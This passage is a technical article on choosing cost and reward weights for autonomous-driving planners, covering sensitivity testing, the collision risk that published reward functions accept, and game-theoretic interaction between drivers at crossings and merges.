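A planner that improves a single trajectory bit by bit may also get stuck in a local minimum and keep its old manoeuvre after a weight change has given another a lower cost. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, reduce this risk in a system that corrects a learned planner's trajectories. The system optimises from several starting guesses, such as braking, pressing on and dodging sideways, then follows the lowest-cost result that keeps enough clearance.

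### A planner judged robust

In *Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Said, Talj and colleagues (2022) varied all the weights at once. Their planner generates a fan of candidate trajectories and scores each on five terms: smoothness, staying near the reference lane, consistency with the previous choice, distance to the first obstacle ahead, and sideways safety. They drew 50 random combinations of weights from wide ranges and simulated each with a model of a Renault Zoé.

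All 50 weight combinations got the car past two stationary obstacles standing 15 metres apart in different lanes, and all 50 overtook a moving obstacle. But with a smoothness weight above 12 per cent or a consistency weight above 13 per cent, the car changed lane late around the stationary obstacles, and its sideways acceleration rose above 4 m/s², enough to throw passengers about. Four of the 50 combinations failed at a tight passage in a longer scenario with several manoeuvres. All four had a sideways-safety weight below 10 per cent and a reference-lane weight above 30 per cent, so the car kept to the lane centre instead of aiming for the middle of the gap.

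Said and colleagues then narrowed the weight ranges to 5–10 per cent for smoothness and consistency, 5–15 per cent for the reference lane and 15–65 per cent for the two safety terms. With each of 50 combinations, the planner completed all the scenarios and kept sideways acceleration below 0.4 g. They concluded that the planner is robust to changes in its weights.

That conclusion holds for the narrowed ranges, which the team chose after seeing where the planner failed. Even within those ranges, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent among possible combinations. Much of the robustness probably comes from other parts of the planner. It checks each candidate trajectory for obstacles before scoring it, and brakes if none leaves enough free road, so even with poor weights it usually picks only among passable trajectories. The test also had just a few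 scenarios, all of which involved getting past obstacles, and none examined what happens when another driver responds to the ego vehicle's move. A combination could succeed in all of them and still fail in a rare layout, as four combinations did when the car reached the tight passage.

Said and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mouhagir and colleagues, whose planner used candidate trajectories of a different shape and was very sensitive to its weights. They suggest that the shape of the trajectories partly determines how much the weights matter.

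### Driving styles on a benchmark

Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvaDrive*, compared weight settings for a learned planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The planner proposes a trajectory, and a simulator follows it for four seconds while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The total score multiplies marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Higher is better in every column:

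| Setting | No collision | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 99.1 | 97.1 | 87.2 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Comfort-focused | 99.0 | 96.5 | 89.0 | 100 | 94.0 |
| Balanced | 98.9 | 96.2 | 91.9 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 100 | 94.9 |

The total score changes by only 1.4 points, but its components move in opposite directions. From the conservative to the aggressive setting, progress gains 6.1 points, while the marks lost for collisions grow from 0.9 to 1.3, or by more than two-fifths. The aggressive setting wins because the extra progress adds more to the total than the extra collisions subtract. That result depends on the weights in the benchmark's own formula, which people also chose.

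The differences are also unreliable. In the paper's main results, the conservative and aggressive styles have the same collision score, 98.9, and differ by only 3.4 points on progress. Jiao and colleagues changed several weights at once and list them in two different orders, so the comparison can't show what any single weight did. Every setting scored 100 for comfort, so the test could not have detected an improvement from a higher comfort weight.

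NAVSIM replays only four seconds of recorded traffic, so the driver behind does not react if the ego vehicle pushes into a gap, and a position that would cause trouble ten seconds later is not penalised. Jiao and colleagues also tested the planner in longer closed-loop drives on another benchmark, Bench2Drive, but they report only the aggressive style there, so how the other styles would have performed is unknown. The aggressive style succeeded on about 40 per cent of the routes and scored 18.8 for comfort, on a different scale from NAVSIM's.

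When the training process also adjusted the weights, it favoured whichever objectives were easiest to improve, and the collision score fell to 89.3.

### Why a weight tuned in one scenario fails in another

The switch point depends on the scene as well as the cost function. In the first example, the wait behind the cyclist was 8 seconds, and the switch point was a closeness weight of four times the delay weight. If the road stays narrow for twice as long, the wait is 16 seconds and the switch point rises to eight times the delay weight. An engineer who chose a ratio of 5 after seeing the car wait on the first road would see it pull out on the second.

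A scenario may also give no information about a weight. An engineer who tunes the planner on scenes where speeding gains nothing has no reason to change the speeding penalty. If the penalty is too small, the engineer finds out only when the car encounters a scene where speeding helps.

Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, looked for weights that would have prevented particular simulated collisions. Weights that prevented one collision often failed to prevent others, so the team began to search for weights that prevented several at once. They concluded that no single configuration was best and rebuilt the planner to change its weights as it drove. That helps if the car identifies its situation correctly, but it also gives the designer more weights to set.

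### How to run a sensitivity test

A sensible first step is to find out which weights affect the car's path in the scenarios. Laurent and colleagues do this quickly by setting each weight to zero, then to ten times its original value, and checking whether the path changes. If it never does, either the scenarios are too easy or the cost term is useless, and there is no point in testing that weight more finely.

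The next job is to vary one weight at a time and look for switch points. For a planner that scores a list of candidates, the engineer can calculate them. Say the planner chooses plan P, and Q is another candidate. Raising the weight on term f by Δ makes the two plans cost the same when

Δ · (f(P) − f(Q)) = J(Q) − J(P)

With a closeness weight of 3 and a delay weight of 1, overtaking the cyclist costs 6 and waiting costs 8, and the plans differ by 2 units of closeness. So Δ is 1, and the planner switches from overtaking to waiting when the closeness weight rises above 4. Repeating this calculation for every other candidate plan gives the nearest switch point for that decision. To find the effect on a whole drive, the engineer has to rerun the simulation, because one different decision changes where the car is for all the later ones.

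The effect of changing a weight should be measured in metres, seconds and m/s², along with the manoeuvre the car made. The planner's cost can't be used to compare runs with different weights, because it changes with the weights even if the car drives identically. Averages can also mislead. If half the runs pass a van at 1.5 metres and half stop behind it, the average describes a manoeuvre the car never made.

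Varying one weight at a time can miss failures that need two changes. All four failures in Said and colleagues' test combined a low sideways-safety weight with a high reference-lane weight, so lowering the first alone might not have exposed them. The weights' effects can also be hard to separate. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) re-examined an earlier planner and found no discernible pattern in how its weights affected curvature; they all seemed to act at once. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten values for each of five weights require 100,000 runs per scenario, or 10,000 if one weight stays fixed to set the scale. Testing random combinations takes fewer runs, and the engineer can then add more where two similar combinations led to different manoeuvres.

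Some of the differences in behaviour between two weight settings will be noise. In *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty*, Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023) repeat each run and use statistics to decide whether a change of weight had an effect, because they found that simulators vary slightly from run to run. To do the same for a learned policy, the engineer would have to train several policies at each setting.

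The methods above don't find rare scenarios that nobody thought to include. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) uses a search algorithm to find them. A collision counts as avoidable if the same planner with different weights would have prevented it. Searching for a collision first and better weights afterwards sometimes found no avoidable collisions, because the first search tended to produce crashes so severe that no weights could prevent them. Searching for both together found more.

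## How much collision risk do published weights accept?

A designer can calculate how often a car would have to crash for its reward function to score driving below staying parked. Unlike a sensitivity test, this calculation doesn't require a working planner or a set of scenarios. Knox and colleagues devised two tests of this kind and applied them to published reward functions.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

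Both tests compare three imaginary drives. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway there. In the third, it never leaves its parking space. The designer adds up the reward for each drive to get three totals, G(success), G(crash) and G(idle).

The simpler test checks whether G(crash) is higher than G(idle). Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake in the trip would rather leave the car parked than send it towards a certain collision, so a reward function that scores the crash higher ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order.

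Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points for a crash. Staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing halfway scores 5 − C. If C is below 5, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked.

The result depends on the length of the trip. With C at 20, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip scores −15, so the reward function passes. On a 50 km trip, the car earns 25 points before crashing halfway and ends with 5, so the same reward function fails.

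### The indifference point

Real trips carry a risk of a crash, not a certainty. The other test looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

If the car's real chance of success is higher than p, driving scores better than parking. Knox and colleagues note that people seem to make a similar judgement when they decide not to drive in severe weather.

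A collision rate is easier to interpret than a probability. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, and the crashed trip adds half a trip's distance, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

This rate is the reward function's indifference point. With C at 100 in the example, crashing halfway scores −95 and p is 95/105, or about 0.905. On average, the car completes 9.5 trips (95 km) for each crash and drives another 5 km on the trip that ends in the crash, so the indifference point is one collision every 100 km.

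In this example, for any C of 5 or more, the weights accept one collision per C kilometres. Each kilometre earns one point and a collision loses C points, so C kilometres of driving offset one collision, whatever the length of the trip.

A designer who wanted the car to be at least as safe as a human driver would still have to choose which drivers to compare it with. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, but a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. C would have to be 829,000 to match the US average and 24,800 to match the San Francisco rate.

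### Nine reward functions from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues estimated the three totals for nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, one of the six, used a reward function that gave 1 point for every metre of progress and subtracted 2 points for moving completely into the other lane. On Knox and colleagues' reading of the damage scale, it subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashed halfway scored about 501 points and a parked car scored 0.

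The other two reward functions ranked the drives correctly but accepted very frequent crashes. One, for crossing junctions, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 per time step. A successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash about −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second limit −1. Trying to cross scored the same on average as sitting still when there were about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing was only about 20 metres long, so that is one collision every 0.11 km.

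The other was for driving through crowds on maps 40 metres across. Its penalty for a collision at v metres per second was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, but the indifference point was still one collision every 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level above the legal limit. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for crowds, would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as this estimate for drunk teenagers. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, so the comparison is rough, but under-reporting is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

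The exact indifference points are less reliable than the overall finding. In the crowd-driving task, a parked car loses 0.1 points per time step until a 120-second limit. Doubling the limit would double the total penalty for staying parked and move the indifference point from 1.02 km to about 0.42 km per collision, without changing any weight. Knox and colleagues also don't discount later rewards, although nearly all the papers did so in training.

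Some later reward functions look no stricter. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision, so one arrival offsets two collisions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so three arrivals offset five such collisions. These comparisons count only the rewards and penalties at the end of a trip. Both papers also reward or penalise behaviour along the way, which could change these ratios, and a driving system can have safeguards outside its reward function.

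### A reward function from 2026

Sisask and colleagues trained their self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They do not give an indifference point, so the figures here are rough estimates from their published coefficients. At the strictest setting, which they used for testing, a collision with another vehicle at v metres per second subtracts 1 + 0.1v points. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 points, and waypoints are about 5 seconds apart at the speed limit.

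At a steady 10 m/s, on a road where that is the speed limit, the car reaches a waypoint every 50 metres and earns 5 points per kilometre. It loses 2 points in a crash at that speed and earns them back in 0.4 km of driving, so the indifference point is one collision every 0.4 km.

Knox and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. A route has at most eight waypoints, so at this speed the longest route covers 400 metres and earns 2 points. A car that crashes halfway earns 1 point and loses 2, for a total of −1, so staying parked scores higher, as it should. But p is only one third, so driving breaks even when two runs crash for every one completed.

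This estimate leaves out the small rewards and penalties at each time step. For a car that drives smoothly, the main one is a bonus for moving, and including it would lower the estimate to about 0.38 km. Speed makes a bigger difference, because the indifference point at v m/s is 20v(1 + 0.1v) metres per collision, which is 150 metres at 5 m/s and 1.2 km at 20 m/s. The penalty for a crash at 20 m/s is only one and a half times the penalty at 10 m/s, although the car has four times the kinetic energy.

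| Reward function or group of drivers | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|
| Crossing junctions (2018) | 0.11 |
| Tartu self-play at its strictest, at 10 m/s (2026) | 0.4 |
| Driving through crowds (2019) | 1.02 |
| Drunk US drivers aged 16–17, rough estimate | about 2,000 |
| Human drivers in San Francisco | 24,800 |
| US drivers, police-reported crashes | 829,000 |

### Why trained policies crash less often than that

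The indifference point compares driving with staying parked, but a car on the road can also slow down, wait or change lane. Suppose the Tartu car is travelling at 10 m/s and could avoid a possible collision by waiting 2 seconds. The delay reduces its waypoint rewards by about 0.1 points and the penalty for a crash is 2 points, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above 5 per cent. At this setting a crash also ends the run, so the car loses the rewards for any waypoints still ahead. If all eight waypoints are still ahead, the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent.

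When a policy that maximises its reward gives up this little reward to avoid a crash, it can crash much less often than its indifference point would allow. Raising the penalty may then have little further effect. In Tartu, vehicles hit the road edge equally often at every off-road penalty coefficient above 0.25, and Sisask and colleagues suggest that this is because they gain so little by hitting it.

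A trained policy can crash far less often than its reward weights would accept. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. The reward settings in their long safety test subtracted 3 + 0.1v points for a collision, where v is speed in m/s, or 4 points at 10 m/s. At that speed, the reward for moving forward comes to 0.25 points per kilometre, so 16 km of smooth driving would offset a collision, or less if the points for reaching goals were included. The trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road, which is nearly 200,000 times the 16 km.

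The test conditions were favourable. Copies of the same policy drove every vehicle with cautious settings, without the random disturbances to vehicle motion used in training, and made 15 decisions a second, up from about three in training. Other traffic could be harder, since *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that self-play planners that rarely collided among their own copies collided more often among cars driven by a different model. Even so, an indifference point clearly predicts poorly how often a trained policy will crash.

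A low indifference point still matters where avoiding a risk takes time. At the Tartu settings, a planner would accept a delay of at most 0.4 seconds to remove a 1 per cent chance of a collision at 10 m/s, or 0.8 seconds with all eight waypoints still ahead. Most people would probably wait longer to avoid that chance of hitting somebody. The total reward is also a poor indicator of failed training, because a policy that crashed once per kilometre would earn 5 points and lose 2, and so still score higher than a parked car.

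### Can a learner cope with a realistic penalty?

Knox and colleagues discuss a practical argument for small collision penalties. A policy crashes constantly at the start of training. If the penalty for each crash is large, staying still can score better than driving that badly, so the learning algorithm can settle on staying still and the policy never gets the practice it needs to improve.

In the 10 km example, a beginner that crashes every 2 km earns 1 point per kilometre and loses an average of C/2 points per kilometre to crashes. If C is 100, it loses a net 49 points per kilometre, so parking is far better. If C is 1, it gains a net half point per kilometre, so driving scores better than parking.

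*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that too large a penalty for leaving the lane can teach the car to wait for the episode to end. The paper describes its collision penalty of 200 points as large, but a car travelling at 7 m/s earns nearly 7 points per time step and would make up the loss in 29 steps. In simulations of pedestrians, *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found that agents reached their destinations most reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05, and less reliably with a higher or lower one.

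Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it already drives, whereas the true reward describes the task and should be the same for beginners and experts. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training. In the second approach, the designer sets the true penalty from the risk that would be acceptable on a real road, then starts training with a much smaller penalty and raises it to the true value as the policy improves. The smaller penalty is a temporary form of reward shaping, so it no longer affects which policy is best once the true value is in place.

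In the 10 km example, C would have to stay below the number of kilometres the policy currently drives per crash. It could be 1 for the beginner policy and 40 once the policy drove 50 km per crash.

*Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used this kind of schedule, starting training with no collision penalty and gradually increasing it. The paper warns that the changing penalty gives noisy targets to the part of the learner that predicts future reward, which can lead the policy to settle on a poor solution.

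In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) changed several weights over five stages of training in CARLA. As the routes grew longer, they shifted the emphasis from progress towards route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules. The resulting policy reached its goal in all 20 test drives at the hardest stage, while a version with neither the changing weights nor the staged routes succeeded 55 per cent of the time.

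This is good evidence that changing the weights during training can help, but it has little bearing on Knox and colleagues' proposal. The crash penalty in CORAL is separate from the weights that change, and the reward for completing the same route is 2.6 times as high in the last stage as in the first. The policy also did about as well without its lidar readings, which measure the distance to obstacles, so the benchmark can hardly have tested obstacle avoidance.

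Raising the penalty to match human safety would also make learning harder, because the policy would crash very rarely as it approached that standard. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 1.6 billion km of driving in their full training run. At one crash per 829,000 km, that run would contain only about 1,900 crashes.

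## Why do other drivers make the weights harder to set?

Other drivers respond to what the ego vehicle does, unlike the parked van and the cyclist, which behaved the same way regardless. One driver brakes to let a merging car in, and another speeds up to close the gap. The outcome depends on their priorities as well as the ego vehicle's weights, so an engineer can set sensible weights and still not know who will go first.

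### What a fixed forecast leaves out

A car may have to join a dense line of traffic from a slip road. If its planner forecasts that every car in the line will keep its speed and spacing, it finds no gap and stops where the lane ends. A human driver would edge across, and the car behind would probably slow down. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* uses this kind of lane change to show that autonomous cars and human drivers influence each other. A more accurate forecast of the same type wouldn't help, because the cars in the line do keep their spacing until another car tries to merge.

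Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, also argue that planners become too cautious when they predict first and respond afterwards. MIT CSAIL's 2019 article *Predicting people's driving personalities* attributes self-driving cars' hesitation at four-way stops to software that assumed all humans act the same way. It suggests that this hesitation may be why most incidents involved impatient drivers hitting the cars from behind.

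A game-theoretic planner can represent this mutual adjustment, but it needs a cost function for every driver. If each cost function has five terms, four cars have 16 free ratios between weights, 12 of which belong to the other drivers.

### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the car that goes has a cost of 0 and the car that yields has a cost of 2 for the delay. If both yield, neither moves, and each has a cost of 3. If both go, they crash, and each has a cost of w.

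| | Other car yields | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle goes** | Ego 0, other 2 | Ego w, other w |
| **Ego vehicle yields** | Ego 3, other 3 | Ego 2, other 0 |

If w is below 2, the penalty for crashing is smaller than the penalty for waiting, so each car goes regardless of what the other does, and they crash. Few reward functions penalize crashes so lightly. Even in the Tartu reward function, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is about 20 times the penalty for a 2-second wait, which corresponds to a w of about 40.

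When w is above 2, the game has two equilibria in which each car makes a definite choice. In one, the ego vehicle goes and the other car yields, and in the second they swap roles. In both, neither car can do better by changing only its own plan. Raising w from 10 to 1,000 penalises a crash far more heavily but leaves both equilibria in place, and because the cars have identical costs, no value of w favours either equilibrium.

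The software will still return an answer, but which one may depend on a detail of the algorithm. In a common method, the cars take turns switching to their best response. If the search starts with both cars yielding, the first to update switches to going and the second keeps yielding. If it starts with both going, the first to update switches to yielding. The starting guess therefore determines which car goes first. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that the equilibrium in its highway planner can depend on both the starting plans and the order in which the vehicles update.

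A leader-follower model removes the ambiguity, because at w = 10 the car that commits first goes and the other yields. Engle and colleagues object that this gives the leader an unfair advantage and can make it overly aggressive. The other driver may also believe they are the leader.

Weights have more say when the cars' positions already favour one of them. Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose lane was about to end. It started 2 metres ahead of a car in the next lane and was travelling 5 m/s faster. They gave it three sets of weights and solved the game in two ways:

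| Style | Safety, comfort and efficiency weights | Time of merging decision, Nash | Time of merging decision, leader-follower | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10%, 10%, 80% | 2.24 s | 2.72 s | Ahead |
| Normal | 50%, 30%, 20% | 5.04 s | 5.36 s | Ahead |
| Conservative | 70%, 20%, 10% | 7.00 s | 7.18 s | Behind |

Here the ego vehicle's own weights did determine the order. The type of game had less effect on the timing, but when the conservative car decided to merge, it was travelling at 17 m/s in the Nash version and 11 m/s in the leader-follower version. The simulated neighbour also followed a cost function that the planner knew, which no real driver does.

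### If both drivers act at random

The crossing game has a third equilibrium, in which each car goes with some probability. Game theorists call it a mixed equilibrium. Let q be the probability that the other car goes. The ego vehicle's expected costs are

going: q·w

yielding: 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q

Going and yielding have the same expected cost when q = 3/(w + 1), so at that value the ego vehicle can choose between them at random. The same reasoning applies to the other car. For w = 10, each car goes with a probability of 3/11, or about 27 per cent. Both go about 7 per cent of the time, both yield 53 per cent of the time, and one goes while the other yields 40 per cent of the time. The expected cost is 2.73 each, which is higher than the cost of yielding to a car that is certain to go.

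If the designer raises only the ego vehicle's w, from 10 to 20, the other car's probability falls from 3/11 to 3/21, or about 14 per cent, because that is the probability that makes the ego vehicle indifferent. The ego vehicle's own probability stays at 27 per cent because it depends on the other car's w, which hasn't changed. Making the ego vehicle more averse to crashes therefore makes only the other car more careful in the new equilibrium.

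A planner with a fixed forecast responds to a higher weight as a designer would expect. If it forecasts a 20 per cent chance that the other car goes, then at w = 10 going has a cost of 2 and yielding has a cost of 2.8, so the planner goes. At w = 20 going has a cost of 4, so the planner yields.

The mixed equilibrium is a fragile prediction because neither car has an incentive to keep to it. If the ego vehicle estimates that the other car goes 25 per cent of the time, it should always go, and at 30 per cent it should always yield. A small error in the estimate therefore makes it take the same action every time, and if the other driver notices, the pair will probably settle into one of the other two equilibria. The calculation also requires each driver to know the other's costs.

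Studies of human behavior also suggest that other drivers go more often when they know a car has a high collision weight, whereas in the mixed equilibrium they go less often. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* discusses studies in which people who know that self-driving cars are risk-averse tend to take advantage of them. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes the same temptation for people on foot, who weigh the gain against the downside of breaking a social rule. This behavior fits the equilibrium in which the cautious car always yields. Other drivers go because they expect the ego vehicle to stop, and it stops because it detects them going.

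### When the planner is wrong about the other driver

The planner at the crossing also has to assume a value for the other driver's w. Suppose it assumes 10 and picks the equilibrium in which the ego vehicle goes first. If the true value is 4, the other driver still yields. If it is 1.5, perhaps because the driver is late and has misjudged the danger, they also go and the cars collide, even though the ego vehicle's own weights are the same.

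One remedy is to replace the single assumption with probabilities. Lin and Tian describe Bayesian games, which represent uncertainty about what other drivers intend. If a share s of drivers never yield, the rest yield to a car that has clearly committed itself, and the ego vehicle's collision weight w is 10, then committing has an average cost of 10 × s and waiting has a cost of 2. The ego vehicle should therefore commit only if fewer than one driver in five refuses to yield. At w = 20, the limit is one in ten. The collision weight affects the decision again, but someone has to estimate s, which may differ between towns and times of day.

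Another approach is to ask how wrong the assumed costs can be before the solution fails. Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, define a robustness margin for this purpose. It is the largest error in the assumed costs that is certain to leave the chosen plans an equilibrium. To find it, take each driver in turn, keep everyone else's plan fixed, and calculate how much each alternative plan would add to that driver's cost. The margin is half the smallest of these increases:

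margin = ½ · min [cost of an alternative plan − cost of the equilibrium plan]

The factor of one half is needed because the true cost of the equilibrium plan may be higher than assumed while the true cost of the alternative is lower than assumed.

In the crossing game at w = 10, one equilibrium has the ego vehicle go first while the other car yields. Yielding instead would raise the ego vehicle's cost from 0 to 3, and going instead would raise the other car's cost from 2 to 10. The margin is half the smaller increase, or 1.5. Raising w above 5 doesn't increase the margin, because the ego vehicle's increase of 3 is then always the smaller one. The margin allows for the worst combination of errors anywhere in the table. If the planner is wrong only about the other driver's w, it can be off by up to 8 before the equilibrium fails.

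The margin is measured in units of cost, so it does not directly show how large an error in a weight can be tolerated. An error in someone's delay weight changes their cost by the error multiplied by the seconds of delay, so an error that is harmless on a short wait may change the outcome on a long one.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated cars that start in the same lane of a two-lane road. A fast car will come too close to a slower one ahead unless one of them moves over. A car incurs a cost of 1 point for changing lane, 4 points per half-second for being on a collision course, and 1 point for failing to respect another car's priority. The game has two equilibria. In one the fast car changes lane, and in the other the slow car does. The researchers prefer the first, because the car behind is responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision. Both equilibria have a margin of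 0.5, so the margin can't be used to choose between them.

Some games are easy to solve because a single function tracks every driver's gains and losses, and minimising it gives an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' game isn't one of these, because the priority rule treats the drivers differently, so they replaced it with the closest game that is. The replacement changed no cost by more than 0.125. Because that is less than the margin of 0.5, both equilibria were guaranteed to survive. The plans that minimised the single function were also the ones the researchers preferred, with the fast car changing lane.

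This is a sound check on the approximation, but it doesn't show that the planner works when it misjudges people. The team could calculate the 0.125 because it knew both sets of costs. Nobody has a human driver's true cost function to compare with the assumed one, although researchers try to estimate it from recorded driving.

The margin also shrinks as the planner considers more options, because neighbouring plans then differ less in cost. It is smaller, for example, if a car can choose any whole-number acceleration from −3 to 3 m/s² than if it can choose only −3, −1, 1 or 3. Liu and colleagues conclude that games may be more reliable at predicting whether a driver will yield than how hard the driver will brake. A small margin hardly matters if the only plan close enough in cost to replace the predicted one is to brake slightly harder. It is much more serious if the close alternative is to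 not yield at all.

### Choosing an equilibrium on purpose

Since the cars' own costs may leave several equilibria, a designer can add a rule for choosing among them. Engle and colleagues do this by weighting the drivers. Their method finds the equilibrium with the lowest value of

J = α·J1 + (1 − α)·J2

where J1 and J2 are the two cars' costs and α, between 0 and 1, is the priority of car 1. In the crossing game with w above 2, the equilibrium in which car 1 goes first scores 2(1 − α), and the one in which car 2 goes first scores 2α. Car 1 therefore goes first when α is above 0.5. Engle and colleagues found the same switch at 0.5 in a simulated four-way junction.

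The method runs one search inside another. The outer search builds up plans for all the cars one second at a time, starting with those that score best on J. For each candidate, the inner search holds the other cars' plans fixed and checks whether any single car could have reached the same position and speed at the same moment at a lower cost. If so, the outer search drops the candidate and every plan that extends it. This never discards an equilibrium, because under that test the opening part of an equilibrium is always an equilibrium too. But the test can miss a car that would gain by ending up somewhere else.

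In a merge across three lanes, lowering the merging car's priority and raising the penalty on closeness produced four distinct manoeuvres, ranging from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one. On a racetrack, however, one car stayed stuck behind another at the first corner even with high priority, because there was no equilibrium in which it got past. Most two-car problems took less than 5 seconds to solve, while one with three cars took nearly nine minutes, so the method is not yet fast enough to replan in traffic.

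Weighting the drivers also gives the designer another number to set, one the other drivers don't know. Engle and colleagues tested what happens when cars follow different equilibria, and in most cases the cars collided. When each car instead replanned at every step and chose the equilibrium with the lowest cost to itself, the cars still collided in almost every scenario. In the crossing game, this amounts to each driver choosing the equilibrium in which that driver goes first.

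The test is harsh, since every car makes the most selfish choice and can revise it only once a second. The paper also gives no exact counts. Still, the test shows that frequent replanning may not be enough when two planners disagree about who has priority. Engle and colleagues suggest that similar mismatches may help to explain crashes in which a driver misjudges another's path or speed, a factor in at least 13 per cent of US accidents, though that category must also include drivers who simply misread a speed.

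Traffic law already settles many such disagreements, because everyone knows who has priority. But adding the law to the cost function as a weighted penalty may not be enough. Liu and colleagues' game included a penalty for ignoring priority, and the equilibrium they liked less remained. The crossing game shows how this can happen. Suppose the other car has priority and the planner adds a penalty r to the ego vehicle's cost of going. If the other car hesitates, the ego vehicle's cost is r for going and 3 for yielding. Unless r exceeds 3, the planner can still find an equilibrium in which the ego vehicle takes the other driver's turn.

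### How much selfish driving can cost

If every car minimises only its own cost, their total cost may be higher than necessary. Economists measure this with the price of anarchy, which is the highest total cost at any equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any set of plans. In the crossing game at w = 1.5, both cars go and the total cost is 3. If one had yielded, the total would have been 2, so the price of anarchy is 1.5.

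In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) derive an upper limit on this ratio for a class of driving games. They split each driver's cost into a personal part, such as travel time and comfort, and a shared part that depends on closeness to others. They define α* as the largest number for which every driver's personal cost is at least α* times their shared cost, both at the equilibria and at the best joint outcome.

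In the simplest version, the cost of using a patch of road grows in proportion to the number of cars that are on or near it. The researchers' formula then reduces to

price of anarchy ≤ (5 + 3α*) / (2 + 3α*)

The limit is 2.5 when personal costs are negligible, 1.6 when α* is 1, and about 1.09 when α* is 10. It falls because drivers who care mostly about their own comfort and timing have little effect on each other's costs. If the cost of crowding grows with the square of the number of cars, the limit with negligible personal costs rises to about 9.6.

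The weights affect the limit through α*. If the cars' plans stayed the same, doubling every car's closeness weight would halve α*. An α* of 1 would fall to 0.5, for example, and the limit would rise from 1.6 to about 1.86. Raising every car's closeness weight therefore weakens the guarantee, though the actual driving may well improve.

Zanardi and colleagues also estimated the ratio in simulated junctions and merges with two to four cars. They trained the cars' policies separately several times and compared the worst result with the best they had found, including results from policies that controlled all the cars jointly. The ratios ran from 1.16 to 1.41. These are underestimates, because the team could not find every equilibrium. The formula also strictly covers only drivers who commit to a whole trajectory in advance. Even with the same rewards, the cars learned to cross the junction in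 different orders in different training runs.

A low price of anarchy does not show that the outcome is safe. At w = 0.5, both cars at the crossing go and crash, for a total cost of 1. Every other outcome has a higher total cost, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. The ratio compares outcomes using the drivers' own cost functions, so it can be low even when the cars crash if those functions set the cost of a crash too low.

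### Giving weight to other people's costs

A designer can also make the ego vehicle less selfish by putting other drivers' costs into its own cost function. Many researchers do this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much a person values their own outcome against someone else's. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) expresses it as an angle φ. Written in costs, the formula is

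total cost = cos φ · (own cost) + sin φ · (other person's cost)

At 0° the driver counts only their own cost, at 45° both equally, and at 90° only the other person's. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. The paper uses only angles between 0° and 90°, so that the car will yield to pedestrians when that avoids danger.

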